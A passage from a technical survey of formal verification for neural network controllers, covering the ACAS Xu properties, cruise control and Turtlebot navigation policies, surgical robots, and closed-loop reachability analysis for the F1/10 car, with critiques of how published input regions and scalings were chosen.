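- Any network with that property, together with the conversion code, meets the requirement in physical units.
- Any program that uses a component meeting that requirement is safe.

A verifier provides the first proof. Cordeiro and colleagues compared eight tools, and only Vehicle, a specification language introduced in *Vehicle* (2022), addressed the embedding gap.

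In Vehicle, the engineer writes the requirement in physical units and includes the conversion in the specification. For the car in the crosswind, the conversion is (x + 4)/8, which maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. Vehicle's compiler converts the limits of ±3.25 metres to 0.09375 and 0.90625. It also has to rewrite the output property, which depends on the readings. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted current and previous readings, the property becomes 2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25. The compiler produces one query for values that are too high and another for values that are too low. A road engineer could easily check the original limits but would be unlikely to notice a mistake in the converted ones.

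If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres. Daggitt and colleagues also proved in the proof assistant Agda that the compiler's queries are equivalent to the specification, although the proof treats the network as a function on real numbers. Vehicle could already export specifications to Agda, and in 2026 Daggitt and colleagues added export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. They proved in all four that the car stays on the road indefinitely.

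A compiler like this prevents slips in the algebra, but it can't tell whether the engineer has supplied the right conversion.

### A head-on encounter in ACAS Xu

An input region for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks looks simple but involves many choices. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Which of the 45 networks it uses depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

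Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks in 2017. The third, φ3, requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The table gives the input region for φ3 in physical units and in the numbers the network receives. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, lists the latter to many more digits. CAISAR is a platform that sends one specification to several verifiers.

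| Input | Physical range | Network input |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Bearing of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading relative to own | 3.10 to 3.1416 radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

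Katz and colleagues checked φ3 on 42 networks and got UNSAT for all of them, in just under eight hours total. The aircraft in this region are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would barely change their paths in that time. The property is therefore more useful as a check that the network behaves sensibly than as evidence that it prevents collisions. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues later studied the networks together with the movement of the aircraft.

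The region also leaves out about half of the head-on encounters. Headings run from −π to π, and at both ends the intruder is flying straight towards the other aircraft. A heading of −3.12 radians is just over a degree from head-on, but the condition "at least 3.10" excludes it. Covering the missing encounters would take a second box, with headings from −π to −3.10.

To convert an input, the engineer subtracts a mean and divides by a range. The header of an ACAS Xu network file reposted on auro.re lists these constants. For distance, the mean is 19,791.091 feet and the range is 60,261 feet, so 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 19,791.091)/60,261 = −0.3035. A difference of 0.001 on this scale is about 60 feet, so rounding the limits in the table to three decimals would give a region from 1,472 to 1,773 feet and leave out the last 27 feet. Rounding both limits outwards avoids the gap.

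Outputs also need converting if the property compares them with a fixed number. Another of the ten properties, φ1, requires the clear-of-conflict score to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower, and CAISAR's version of this limit is 3.9911. The distance limit in φ1, 55,947.691 feet, converts to exactly 0.6 in network units, so someone apparently chose it in those units and then worked out the feet.

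The official Vehicle tutorial also uses φ3, but it converts the aircraft's own speed incorrectly, dividing by 1,200 instead of the 1,100 in the network file. The lower limit of 980 feet per second becomes 0.275 and the upper limit of 1,200 becomes 0.458. Under the network's original scaling, these values correspond to 952.5 and about 1,154 feet per second. The query therefore includes speeds that φ3 excludes, and an UNSAT answer would not cover the top 46 feet per second of φ3's speed range. Comments in the tutorial file also label the distance in metres, though the numbers are in feet.

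The tutorial runs its query on a single network and gets a counterexample at a distance of 1,799.99 feet. The counterexample's value for own speed, printed as 980, is outside the intended region because of the scaling error. A correctly scaled query might still find a violation, but it wouldn't necessarily matter, because this network handles encounters in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 60 seconds. They would pass each other safely within one second. Presumably for this reason, Katz and colleagues left this network out of φ3, along with the networks for the same previous advisory with 80 and 100 seconds of vertical separation left.

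A norm ball has a single radius, which doesn't show how much error it allows in each input's physical units. Katz and colleagues tested how far the inputs could move from five arbitrary points before one of the networks changed its advisory. For three points, the advisory stayed the same up to a radius of 0.1, and for the other two it changed at a radius between 0.025 and 0.05. If these radii apply to the normalized inputs, as seems likely, a radius of 0.025 allows errors of about 1,500 feet in distance, 9 degrees in each angle and 30 feet per second in speed. A real sensor is unlikely to make errors in those proportions, so a box with a separate limit for each input would describe its errors better.

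### Near and far in adaptive cruise control

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a study from 2022, trained networks to imitate a production car's conventional adaptive cruise control, which also holds the speed set by the driver when the road ahead is clear. The networks have three inputs:

- the car's own speed vp, from 0 to 50 metres per second
- the speed vr of the car ahead relative to it, from −50 to 50 metres per second
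- the distance D between the two cars, from 0 to 150 metres

The output is an acceleration a, in metres per second squared. Each network has two fixed settings, the headway time TH, which determines the minimum safe distance TH × vp, and an extra margin D0. Demarchi and colleagues had no car simulator, so they drew a million random inputs for each combination of settings and recorded the production controller's responses. Their published results are for TH = 1.5 seconds and D0 = 5 metres, with three networks: Net0 with 30 ReLU neurons, Net1 with 90 and Net2 with 70.

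All three properties use the full box of input ranges, and two add a linear constraint with a tolerance ε in metres. The table shows results from the complete setting of the paper's verifier, NeVer2.

| Property | Extra condition on the input | Required output | ε = 0 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutBounds | None | −3 ≤ a ≤ 1 | Proved for all three | Proved for all three |
| Near0 | D ≤ 1.5vr + 5 − ε | −3 ≤ a ≤ 0 | False for all three | Proved for Net2 only |
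| Far0 | D ≥ 1.5vr + 5 + ε | 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 | False for all three | Proved for Net0 only |

Every check finished in less than a minute. NeVer2 also has faster settings that approximate some or all of the neurons. These settings print "False" whenever they fail to find a proof, so their "False" means "unknown". For example, they all printed "False" for Near0 on Net2 with ε = 20, although the property is true.

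The regions make the failures at ε = 0 almost inevitable. Near0 and Far0 share the boundary D = 1.5vr + 5, where one forbids positive accelerations and the other forbids negative ones. A network can satisfy both only if it outputs exactly zero everywhere on that boundary, which can't be expected of a network trained on samples. The results don't show whether a violation was an acceleration of 0.001 or of 1, and only the larger one would matter to a driver.

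A tolerance of 20 metres separates the regions but leaves a band 40 metres wide where neither property applies. A larger tolerance makes Near0 easier to prove because the property then covers fewer situations. Since 1.5vr + 5 is never more than 80, the region for Near0 is empty for any ε above 80, and every network would pass.

OutBounds holds everywhere, but it is a weak requirement because a line of code that clips the output to the range from −3 to 1 would guarantee it for any network.

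A more basic problem is that Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance using the car's own speed vp, but their formulas for the Near0 and Far0 regions use the relative speed vr. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind another car at the same speed, their definition requires a distance of 1.5 × 30 = 45 metres, plus the 5-metre margin, so the car is much too close. But vr is zero, so the formulas place this situation in the *far* region, even with ε = 20, and Far0 requires the car not to brake. If NeVer2 checked the formulas as printed, the proof for Net0 establishes that this network never slows the car down in this situation.

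## Safety properties of single decisions and short sequences

The cruise-control networks output an acceleration, so their properties set limits on it. Many robot policies instead score a few possible actions and take the one with the highest score. A safety property for such a policy usually only forbids a particular action in certain situations.

In 2022, Amir and colleagues checked such properties on 780 policies for the lidar robot described earlier. They checked single decisions first, then sequences of 2 and 12 decisions, and finally ran some of the policies on the physical robot.

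### The robot and its policies

The robot is a Turtlebot 3, a small research machine with a footprint of 138 by 178 millimetres. Its seven lidar beams are 30 degrees apart and cover the half-circle in front of it. The forward action moves it 5 centimetres, and the left and right actions turn it 30 degrees on the spot.

Part of this design is meant to make verification easier. The lidar can scan the full circle and measure up to 3.5 metres, but the policy gets only seven readings, capped at one metre. An earlier policy for the same task had 64 neurons in each hidden layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues cut these to 16 neurons per layer and three actions after finding that the smaller networks did about as well.

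The policies were trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. At each step the robot received three times the distance it had moved closer to the target, minus 0.001. Reaching the target added 1 and a collision subtracted 1. There was no penalty for passing close to an obstacle without touching it.

Three training algorithms each produced 260 of the policies. DDQN learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action, Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, and PPO combines the two ideas and limits how far each update can change the policy. Each algorithm ran from 52 random starting points, and each run produced five policies, saved at different stages of training.

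### Three collision rules

The rule against driving into an obstacle straight ahead applies when the front reading is between 0.135 metres, the robot's minimum clearance, and 0.185 metres, one step further out. A forward step from this range uses up some of the clearance the robot needs to turn on the spot, so Amir and colleagues describe a violation as leading to a collision within two steps. The lower limit seems to include a small margin, because the corners of a body this size are only about 0.113 metres from its centre.

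The other six beams must read at least 0.2 metres, which is meant to ensure that the robot has room to turn away. Without that condition, the verifier could return a counterexample in which the robot is boxed in and every action is bad. The target must also be at least 0.2 metres away, so that the robot still has somewhere to go.

Two more rules cover obstacles slightly to one side. They apply the same range, 0.135 to 0.185 metres, to the beam 30 degrees left or right of the front one, and again require at least 0.2 metres on all the others. An obstacle 0.16 metres away on the left beam is 0.16 × sin 30° = 0.08 metres to the side of the robot's centre line. The robot's body extends 0.089 metres to each side, so the robot would hit the obstacle if it drove straight ahead.

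Most combinations of values in these regions correspond to some real scene, because the policy receives only the seven distances and a robot without a map may meet obstacles in almost any arrangement.

### Loops and sliding windows

Amir and colleagues checked whether a robot without a map could get stuck turning back and forth on the spot, a failure that can occur even if the robot never hits anything. They checked for this narrower failure because proving that the robot always reaches its target would require a map.

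The difficulty is that the readings at successive steps depend on each other. If a verifier could choose them freely, it might let a wall appear or vanish between two decisions and return a loop that can't happen. The usual remedy would be a model of the surroundings. Here the beam spacing makes one unnecessary, because the robot turns by exactly the angle between two beams. If the readings from left to right are

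l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇

then after a right turn they are

l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇, l₈

Only l₈ is new. The obstacle that was straight ahead is now 30 degrees to the left, at the same distance. Amir and colleagues call this constraint a *sliding window*. The distance to the target stays the same, and the angle to the target changes by 30 degrees, which is 1/12 on the policy's 0-to-1 scale.

The query for an *alternating loop* contains two copies of the network, one for each decision. The verifier searches for readings where the first copy outputs a right turn and the second a left turn. After the left turn, the robot has its original heading and readings again, so a deterministic policy will repeat the same two turns. The two copies have 18 inputs in total, but only 10 can vary independently: eight lidar distances and the angle and distance to the target.

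The queries for a *left cycle* and a *right cycle* contain 12 copies of the network, all of which must output the same turn, because 12 turns of 30 degrees make a full circle. The robot sees only 12 directions, each in seven of the 12 observations, so the 108 inputs reduce to 14 independent values. The number of neurons doesn't shrink in the same way, and the 12 copies have 384 ReLUs, more than an ACAS Xu network.

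These three queries cover every way the robot can turn on the spot forever in a scene where nothing else moves. The robot has only 12 possible headings while it does so, and the policy always makes the same choice at the same heading. If the robot never drives forward, it either keeps turning the same way and completes a circle, or reverses direction at some point. Suppose it turns right from heading A to heading B and then left back to A. It then turns right again, and alternates between A and B from then on. Longer patterns such as right, right, left, left can't repeat, because they would require two different choices at one heading.

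As printed, however, the encoding requires the scaled target angle to stay between 0 and 1 at both steps of the alternating loop, which excludes the one-twelfth of target directions where the turn carries the angle past the end of the scale. The 12-step queries miss no full circles in this way, because every full circle passes through a heading from which the remaining 11 turns stay on the scale.

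The queries also exclude any loop with a forward step in it. A policy that circles a table forever would satisfy all three.

### What the verifier found

Amir and colleagues used the Marabou verifier to check six properties of each of 780 policies, for a total of 4,680 queries with a limit of 12 hours each. The collision queries usually finished within seconds and the alternating-loop queries within minutes. The 12-step queries usually took hours, and about 450 of them timed out, which is 29 per cent of the 12-step queries and 9.6 per cent of all queries.

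The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property, with the number of unanswered queries, if any, in brackets.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead, to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Obstacle ahead, to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Left cycle | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
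| Right cycle | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

In total, 752 policies violated at least one collision rule. Of the 28 that passed all three collision rules, 26 could get stuck in a loop. The other two, both trained with PPO, had no counterexample for any of the six properties.

This can occur alongside the success rates above 96 per cent, because a single reading that leads to a violation is enough for a SAT result, and training may hardly ever produce that reading. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2024) therefore argue in *Formal Verification of DNN for Safety of Robotics Operation* for counting violations instead of only detecting them.

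No algorithm was safest on every property. PPO had the fewest collision violations but did worse than Reinforce on alternating loops. Reinforce's policies were biased toward circling right, with 120 that could do so forever and only five that could circle left forever. Amir and colleagues also checked whether policies kept a good property as training went on. In 21 cases, a DDQN policy was free of a 12-step cycle but a later version from the same starting point was not, compared with 10 cases for Reinforce and one for PPO. More than half of DDQN's 12-step queries went unanswered, so its true count could be higher.

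A gradient search ranked the algorithms differently from the verifier. Across the three collision rules, the search found 671 violations for Reinforce, 405 for DDQN and 345 for PPO, which makes DDQN look almost as safe as PPO. The verifier found 761 for Reinforce, 765 for DDQN and 600 for PPO. The search missed some violations because its range was limited. Each of its 40 steps changed an input by at most 0.01, so the target angle stayed between 0.1 and 0.9, which excluded a fifth of the possible target directions.

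Amir and colleagues present verification as a way to choose a policy from a pool. Proofs suit that purpose well because an UNSAT answer for one policy doesn't depend on how many others the engineer tried. If an engineer instead tests 780 policies on random readings and keeps those with no failures, some will have passed by luck, and a larger pool will contain more of them. But a large pool of defective policies also gives a bug in the verifier more chances to clear one wrongly. A bug that cleared one defective policy in 400 would have wrongly passed about two policies here, as many as passed verification in the study.

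### Over-caution and the physical trials

A policy that never moves forward passes every collision rule, so Amir and colleagues also measured how close an obstacle has to be before a policy refuses to advance. They used the verifier to check whether at least one reading with an obstacle at a given distance straight ahead, and enough room to move, would make the policy choose forward. The desired result here is SAT, which means that such a reading exists. By repeatedly halving the range from 0.18 to 1 metre, they found, to within a centimetre, the shortest distance that gives SAT, using about seven queries per policy.

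Of the two surviving policies, one could move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 metres ahead. The other never moved forward with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres, although its sensors only reach one metre. It therefore could not drive straight up to a target half a metre in front of a wall. The 0.42-metre figure means that the first policy advances for at least one combination of the other sensor readings, but it may not advance for most of them.

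On the physical robot, policies that the verifier had rejected did collide and get stuck in loops. Amir and colleagues documented these trials in a short video but did not give counts. The loops are perhaps the more surprising confirmation, because the argument that a loop repeats forever assumes turns of exactly 30 degrees and identical readings each time round, and a real robot has neither. In simulation, adding one obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left freed it from an alternating loop, and it then drove to the target.

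### Narrow wins

For the policies that passed, the meaning of UNSAT depends on the size of the slack margin. With a margin γ, the output condition becomes:

y_forward > y_left + γ and y_forward > y_right + γ

Amir and colleagues introduced γ because the three algorithms produce scores of very different sizes. For each algorithm, they measured the gap between the two highest scores in about 4,000 ordinary decisions and set γ to the 75th percentile of those gaps. This gave 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. For the loop queries, they divided γ by the number of steps.

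The robot itself applies no such margin and drives forward even if forward's score leads by only 0.001. A PPO policy could therefore choose forward in front of an obstacle with a lead of 4.8, and the query would still return UNSAT. By construction, about three quarters of PPO's ordinary decisions have leads too small to count as violations, so the query would have missed a collision caused by a decision with a typical lead.

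A fixed margin has little to do with safety, as rescaling shows. If an engineer divides all the weights and biases of a policy's last layer by 1,000, the actions keep the same ranking for every input, and the robot behaves as before. But every lead is now 1,000 times smaller, so the collision queries would almost certainly return UNSAT for even the worst policy in the pool. Amir and colleagues used one margin for all 260 policies from an algorithm, so the same effect could favour any policy whose scores happen to be small.

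The margin makes the SAT answers stronger, since each one shows a policy decisively choosing the wrong action. Rerunning the queries with γ = 0 could turn some UNSAT answers into SAT, but could not turn any SAT answer into UNSAT. So at least 752 policies can break a collision rule.

The search for over-caution may partly close this gap for the two surviving policies. The slack values in the paper's appendix apply to the collision and loop queries. If the over-caution search counted every win, however narrow, neither policy drives towards an obstacle between 0.18 and about 0.42 metres straight ahead, at least for the side readings the search allowed.

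### A flat wall

The input region has a gap that doesn't depend on the margin. Suppose the robot faces a flat wall at a distance d. A beam at an angle θ to the front one travels further before it meets the wall, and reads:

d / cos θ

For a wall 0.16 metres ahead, the beams at 30 degrees read 0.16 / 0.866 = 0.185 metres. The collision rule requires at least 0.2 metres on those beams, so it doesn't cover this scene. The rules for obstacles on the left and right don't cover it either, because they require at least 0.2 metres on the front beam.

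| Wall distance (front beam) | Beams at 30° | Beams at 60° | Inside the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m | 0.162 m | 0.28 m | No |
| 0.16 m | 0.185 m | 0.32 m | No |
| 0.17 m | 0.196 m | 0.34 m | No |
| 0.18 m | 0.208 m | 0.36 m | Yes |

The region includes a flat wall only when d is at least 0.2 × cos 30° = 0.173 metres. The range from 0.135 to 0.185 metres is exactly one step wide, so a robot driving straight at a wall makes one decision inside it. If all positions in that range are equally likely, the rule covers that decision about one time in four. In the other cases, a policy could pass all three collision rules, even with no slack margin, and still drive into the wall.

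All three rules do worse on angled walls, and they miss them at every distance if the robot's heading is between about 7 and 23 degrees away from perpendicular to the wall. At those angles, two neighbouring beams have such similar readings that one can't be below 0.185 metres while the other is above 0.2. The rules do cover narrow obstacles well, such as chair legs and posts. At a distance of 0.16 metres, anything less than about 18 centimetres wide fits between the two neighbouring beams.

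The robot is also not trapped in the scenes that the rules leave out. Its corners reach only 0.113 metres from its centre, so it could turn on the spot with a wall 0.16 metres away. Lowering the limit on the two neighbouring beams from 0.2 to 0.155 metres would bring every wall directly ahead into the checked region. The single-step queries took seconds, so the wider check would probably have taken very little time.

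### Random choices

Reinforce and PPO train policies that pick actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the actions' scores. Amir and colleagues trained their policies this way, then treated them as deterministic, always picking the highest-scoring action. The proofs apply only to a robot that also always picks the highest-scoring action.

If the robot kept choosing at random, the collision results would be too favourable. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, never gives an action a probability of zero, so the robot could always drive forward into an obstacle. If forward's score were 4.8 above the next action's and a third action were far behind, which the slack margin would still allow, the robot would choose forward about 99 per cent of the time. The loop results would be too pessimistic, because a robot with a 1 per cent chance of driving forward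 at each step would leave its loop after 100 steps on average. Amir and colleagues note that for random policies their method can show that a violation is possible but not how likely it is, and they leave that question to later work.

### Surgical robots

Researchers have applied the same kind of property to surgery, so far in simulation. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, trained a policy for a robotic arm to grasp the fatty tissue over a kidney tumour and lift it away, moving the tip of the arm in half-millimetre steps. Each of eleven properties corresponds to one limit of a safe workspace and restricts which action may score highest.

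The tool splits the region into pieces until interval bounds prove that the property holds or fails throughout each one. It then reports the share of the region that violates the property, rather than stopping at the first counterexample. A policy penalised during training for leaving the workspace or touching an organ had an average violation rate of 3.07 per cent, against 27.02 per cent for one trained without the penalty. The two policies exposed the tumour about equally well.

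The average does not show how much the violation rate differed between limits. The penalised policy had no violations for nine of the 11 limits, but it violated the limit on the side of the spine in 24.4 per cent of the region. Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but this is true only if the arm's situations are spread evenly over the region. They also ran the policy for 1,000 episodes and found that it rarely entered the violating states, which is evidence from testing rather than verification.

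The experiments also show that a policy can respect some limits and still violate another. A policy penalised for violating only the first three limits never violated those three, but the plot for the workspace's third axis shows that it violated the upper limit on vertical position throughout the region for that property.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari et al., 2023) used verification to select a policy, as the Turtlebot study did. The policy steers a capsule with a camera through a simulated colon at 3 millimetres per second. To keep the network small, the study reduced each camera image to a four-by-four grid of average brightness values. The policy's five actions are up, down, left, right and straight on.

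A bright area usually means the colon wall is close, because the wall reflects the capsule's light. Each of the four properties therefore requires that the policy not steer towards an edge of the image when the squares along that edge have a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the others between 0 and 0.6. Corsi and colleagues applied verification to 300 policies from standard training and 300 from a training method that limits the expected amount of contact with the wall. The table shows how many violated each property.

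| Bright edge | Standard training | Limited wall contact |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 300 | 221 |
| Bottom | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies with no violation | 0 | 3 |

Both training methods produced policies that reached the end of the colon every time, so no one could have identified the three from success rates alone. In one counterexample, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 was enough to turn a safe choice into an unsafe one. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the standard policies all failed at the top edge because that situation was rare in training.

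Corsi and colleagues call the three policies "completely safe", but the four properties don't establish that. A capsule that faces the wall head-on may see an image that is bright in all 16 squares, which is outside the input regions of all four properties. An image with one square at 0.7, or with two bright edges, is also outside them. The properties never forbid going straight, so a policy that always went straight would satisfy all four. Brightness is also only a proxy for distance, and it depends on the lighting. Corsi and colleagues planned tests with varied lighting and a real robot.

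### Studies since 2025

Marzari, a co-author of the colonoscopy work, returned to it in his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*. He reports the same three policies out of 300, still from simulation, and calls this kind of selection a first solution. His main concern is that somebody has to write the properties by hand, which may not be feasible for complex tasks.

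His alternative collects safety properties during training. When the robot does something unsafe, the software adds a rule against repeating that action whenever the sensor readings are close to what they were at that moment. It merges similar rules to keep the list short. Training then penalises the policy according to a sample-based estimate of how often it would break the rules. If the robot hit a flat wall during training, the software would add a rule for it, which might have avoided the gap in the Turtlebot queries. But the rules cover only accidents similar to those that happened in training, and the estimates are statistical.

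Sliding windows have proved harder to apply to newer policies, which tend to move the robot more freely, because the method requires the robot to turn on the spot by exactly the angle between neighbouring beams. The Turtlebot policy in *ROVER* (2025) receives 24 lidar readings and outputs one of five turning speeds while the robot drives forward at a constant speed. Each set of readings is taken from a new position, so the old distances don't just shift by one beam. *ROVER* checks rules about behaviour over time and treats the policy as a black box, whereas a verifier such as Marabou needs the network's weights.

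In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the network's weights in their analysis but covered only small input regions. Their policy takes 20 lidar readings among its inputs and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. For each state recorded on a drive, they allowed an error of up to 0.01 in every observation and computed guaranteed bounds on both speeds. This took 2.5 seconds per state and required small hidden layers of 26 neurons.

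He and colleagues then took the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, simulated the nine combinations for one control interval, and counted the state as safe if none brought the robot too close to an obstacle. They state that the proof covers only the bounds on the speeds, and that the collision check is a sampled test. The result also applies only to states near the recorded ones, whereas the Turtlebot queries covered every reading in a region, including readings no test drive had produced.

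In simulation, the policy of He and colleagues reached the target in 98.3 per cent of episodes, and 99.1 per cent of its states counted as safe. On a physical Clearpath Jackal robot, collisions rose from 1.7 to 8.0 per cent of trials, while the share of safe states was almost unchanged at 99.2 per cent. They take the steady share as a sign that the safety margins carried over to the real robot, but the share may be a poor guide to collisions. In their comparison, a policy trained without safety constraints collided in 15 per cent of episodes and had 98.4 per cent safe states, while another collided in only 4 per cent of episodes but had fewer safe states, 97.4 per cent.

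The policy also has an input that tracks a budget for unsafe steps. In training this input changes at every step, but for verification He and colleagues fixed it at its starting value. If the budget also changes while the robot drives, the certified speed bounds apply to the first decision of an episode but not necessarily to later ones.

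## Safety of the whole control loop

A robot can obey a safety rule at every step and still crash, because each action changes the situation it faces next. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network always brakes fully when an obstacle is less than 30 metres ahead. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 30 metres, it follows the rule but still hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. To avoid the crash, it had to brake earlier, at a distance where the rule did not require braking.

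To rule out this crash, an engineer has to analyse the *closed loop*, which is the network together with the robot's motion and sensing. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a network that has to keep a car at a safe distance over some time horizon. If xₜ is the robot's state at step t, such as its position and speed, the loop is:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(h(xₜ)))

Here h models the sensors, N is the network, and f models the robot's motion. A proof about the loop depends on f and h as much as on N.

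### Reachable sets

The *reachable set* Rₖ contains every state the loop can be in after k steps. Each set follows from the one before:

- R₀ is the set of starting states.
- Rₖ₊₁ = { f(x, N(h(x))) : x in Rₖ }

The robot is safe for k steps if none of the sets from R₀ to Rₖ contains a collision. Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they compute larger sets that are certain to contain them, as with the bounds inside a network.

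For example, suppose a robot is d metres from an obstacle and driving towards it. A network with one neuron sets its speed to v = ReLU(d − 0.25), and the robot moves for half a second between decisions, so the next distance is d − 0.5v. The robot starts between 0.5 and 1 metre away and collides if d reaches zero. When d is at least 0.25, the next distance is 0.5d + 0.125. The table compares the exact sets with those found by passing separate intervals for d and v from step to step.

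| Step | Exact set | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| 1 | [0.375, 0.625] | [0.125, 0.875] |
| 2 | [0.3125, 0.4375] | [−0.1875, 0.875] |

The intervals give a false collision alarm after two steps. The lower bound of 0.125 in the first step combines the shortest distance, 0.5, with the highest speed, 0.75, although the network outputs that speed only at a distance of 1 metre. The same loss of dependence loosens interval bounds inside a network, but here it recurs at every step.

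One remedy is to divide the starting set and analyse each part separately. If the engineer cuts the range at 0.75, the lowest bound after two steps is 0.0625 and the alarm disappears. The alarm returns on the third step, so longer runs need more parts.

Another remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the starting state. Flow*, a tool for systems with continuous motion, stores each variable as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. In the example, the polynomial after one step is 0.5d + 0.125 and the error is zero. Verisig, an early closed-loop verifier, converts the network into a form that Flow* can analyse along with the robot's motion. Manganaris and colleagues report that such early methods often produced sets much larger than the true ones. Developers of general reachability packages, such as CORA and JuliaReach, have since added algorithms designed for networks.

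### Invariants

Safety for k steps doesn't imply safety for k + 1. A robot that starts one metre from an obstacle and moves one centimetre closer at each step is safe for 99 steps and collides on the hundredth.

To prove safety for all time, an engineer can look for an *invariant*, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. If the invariant contains every starting state and no collision state, the robot can never collide. In the example, "d is at least 0.25" is an invariant, because d ≥ 0.25 gives 0.5d + 0.125 ≥ 0.25. It contains the whole starting range and excludes d = 0, so the robot never collides at any future step.

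A verifier can check an invariant with a single query by searching for a d ≥ 0.25 for which d − 0.5 × ReLU(d − 0.25) < 0.25. The query needs one copy of the network however long the robot drives, whereas the Turtlebot queries for a full circle needed 12 copies.

Finding the invariant is harder. The set from 0.3 to 1 metre also contains every starting state and no collision, but it isn't an invariant because the robot moves from 0.3 to 0.275 metres, which is outside the set. The invariance query would return SAT for that set even though the robot is safe.

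The guarantee also depends on how accurate the models are. In the example, the robot could move twice as far per step as the model predicts and still never get closer than 0.25 metres. But if its sensor overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres, the next distance becomes 0.5d − 0.025, and a robot that starts a metre away collides on the fifth step. Any constant overestimate above 0.25 metres eventually causes a collision.

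### Seven seconds of driving

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) computed reachable sets for the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, as it drove along a hallway and round a right-hand corner. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway, and it drove for 7 seconds, taking ten lidar scans a second. They checked whether it always stayed at least 0.3 metres from the walls.

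Ivanov and colleagues used a motion model that tracked the car's position, speed and heading. The throttle was constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second, and the network could only steer, by up to 15 degrees either way. The model left out sideways slip because most verification tools couldn't handle the inverse tangent in that part of the equations. They found that this made little difference to the model's predictions at low speed.

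The sensor model calculated each lidar reading from the car's position and the geometry of the hallway, with no measurement error. As with the Turtlebot's flat wall, a beam at an angle θ from the perpendicular reads d/cos θ. This reading is very sensitive to small turns when the beam is almost parallel to the wall. With the wall a metre away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading by about 1 centimetre when θ is 30 degrees and by 27 centimetres when θ is 75 degrees. Near the corner, a small uncertainty about the car's position can also make it unclear which wall a beam hits, and the verifier has to cover every possibility.

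The lidar unit produces 1,081 beams, but the networks used only 21, 41 or 61 of them. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Ivanov and colleagues trained them with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3, which adds a second network to make training more stable.

They used Verisig for the proofs and cut the starting range into slices 0.5 centimetres wide. If the proof failed, they tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres, and gave up on a network after 10 hours at the narrowest width. The table shows the results.

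| Training | Neurons per layer | Beams | Networks verified | Average time per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 4.5 to 4.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 3.8 to 6.4 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of 100 slices | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – |

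Multiplying this by the number of slices gives about 50 to 470 hours of processor time per network, although an 80-core machine could work on many slices at once. Analysing the network took only 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Most of the rest was spent on the car's motion and the lidar model, so a faster network verifier alone would have saved little time.

The proof covers only one corner. It doesn't apply to the next one because the car reaches top speed before the first turn and so enters the second hallway much faster than it started in the first. To prove that a series of corners is safe, an engineer would have to show that every state in which the car can leave one corner is a safe starting state for the next. Ivanov and colleagues suggested splitting the track in this way as future work.

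### The physical car

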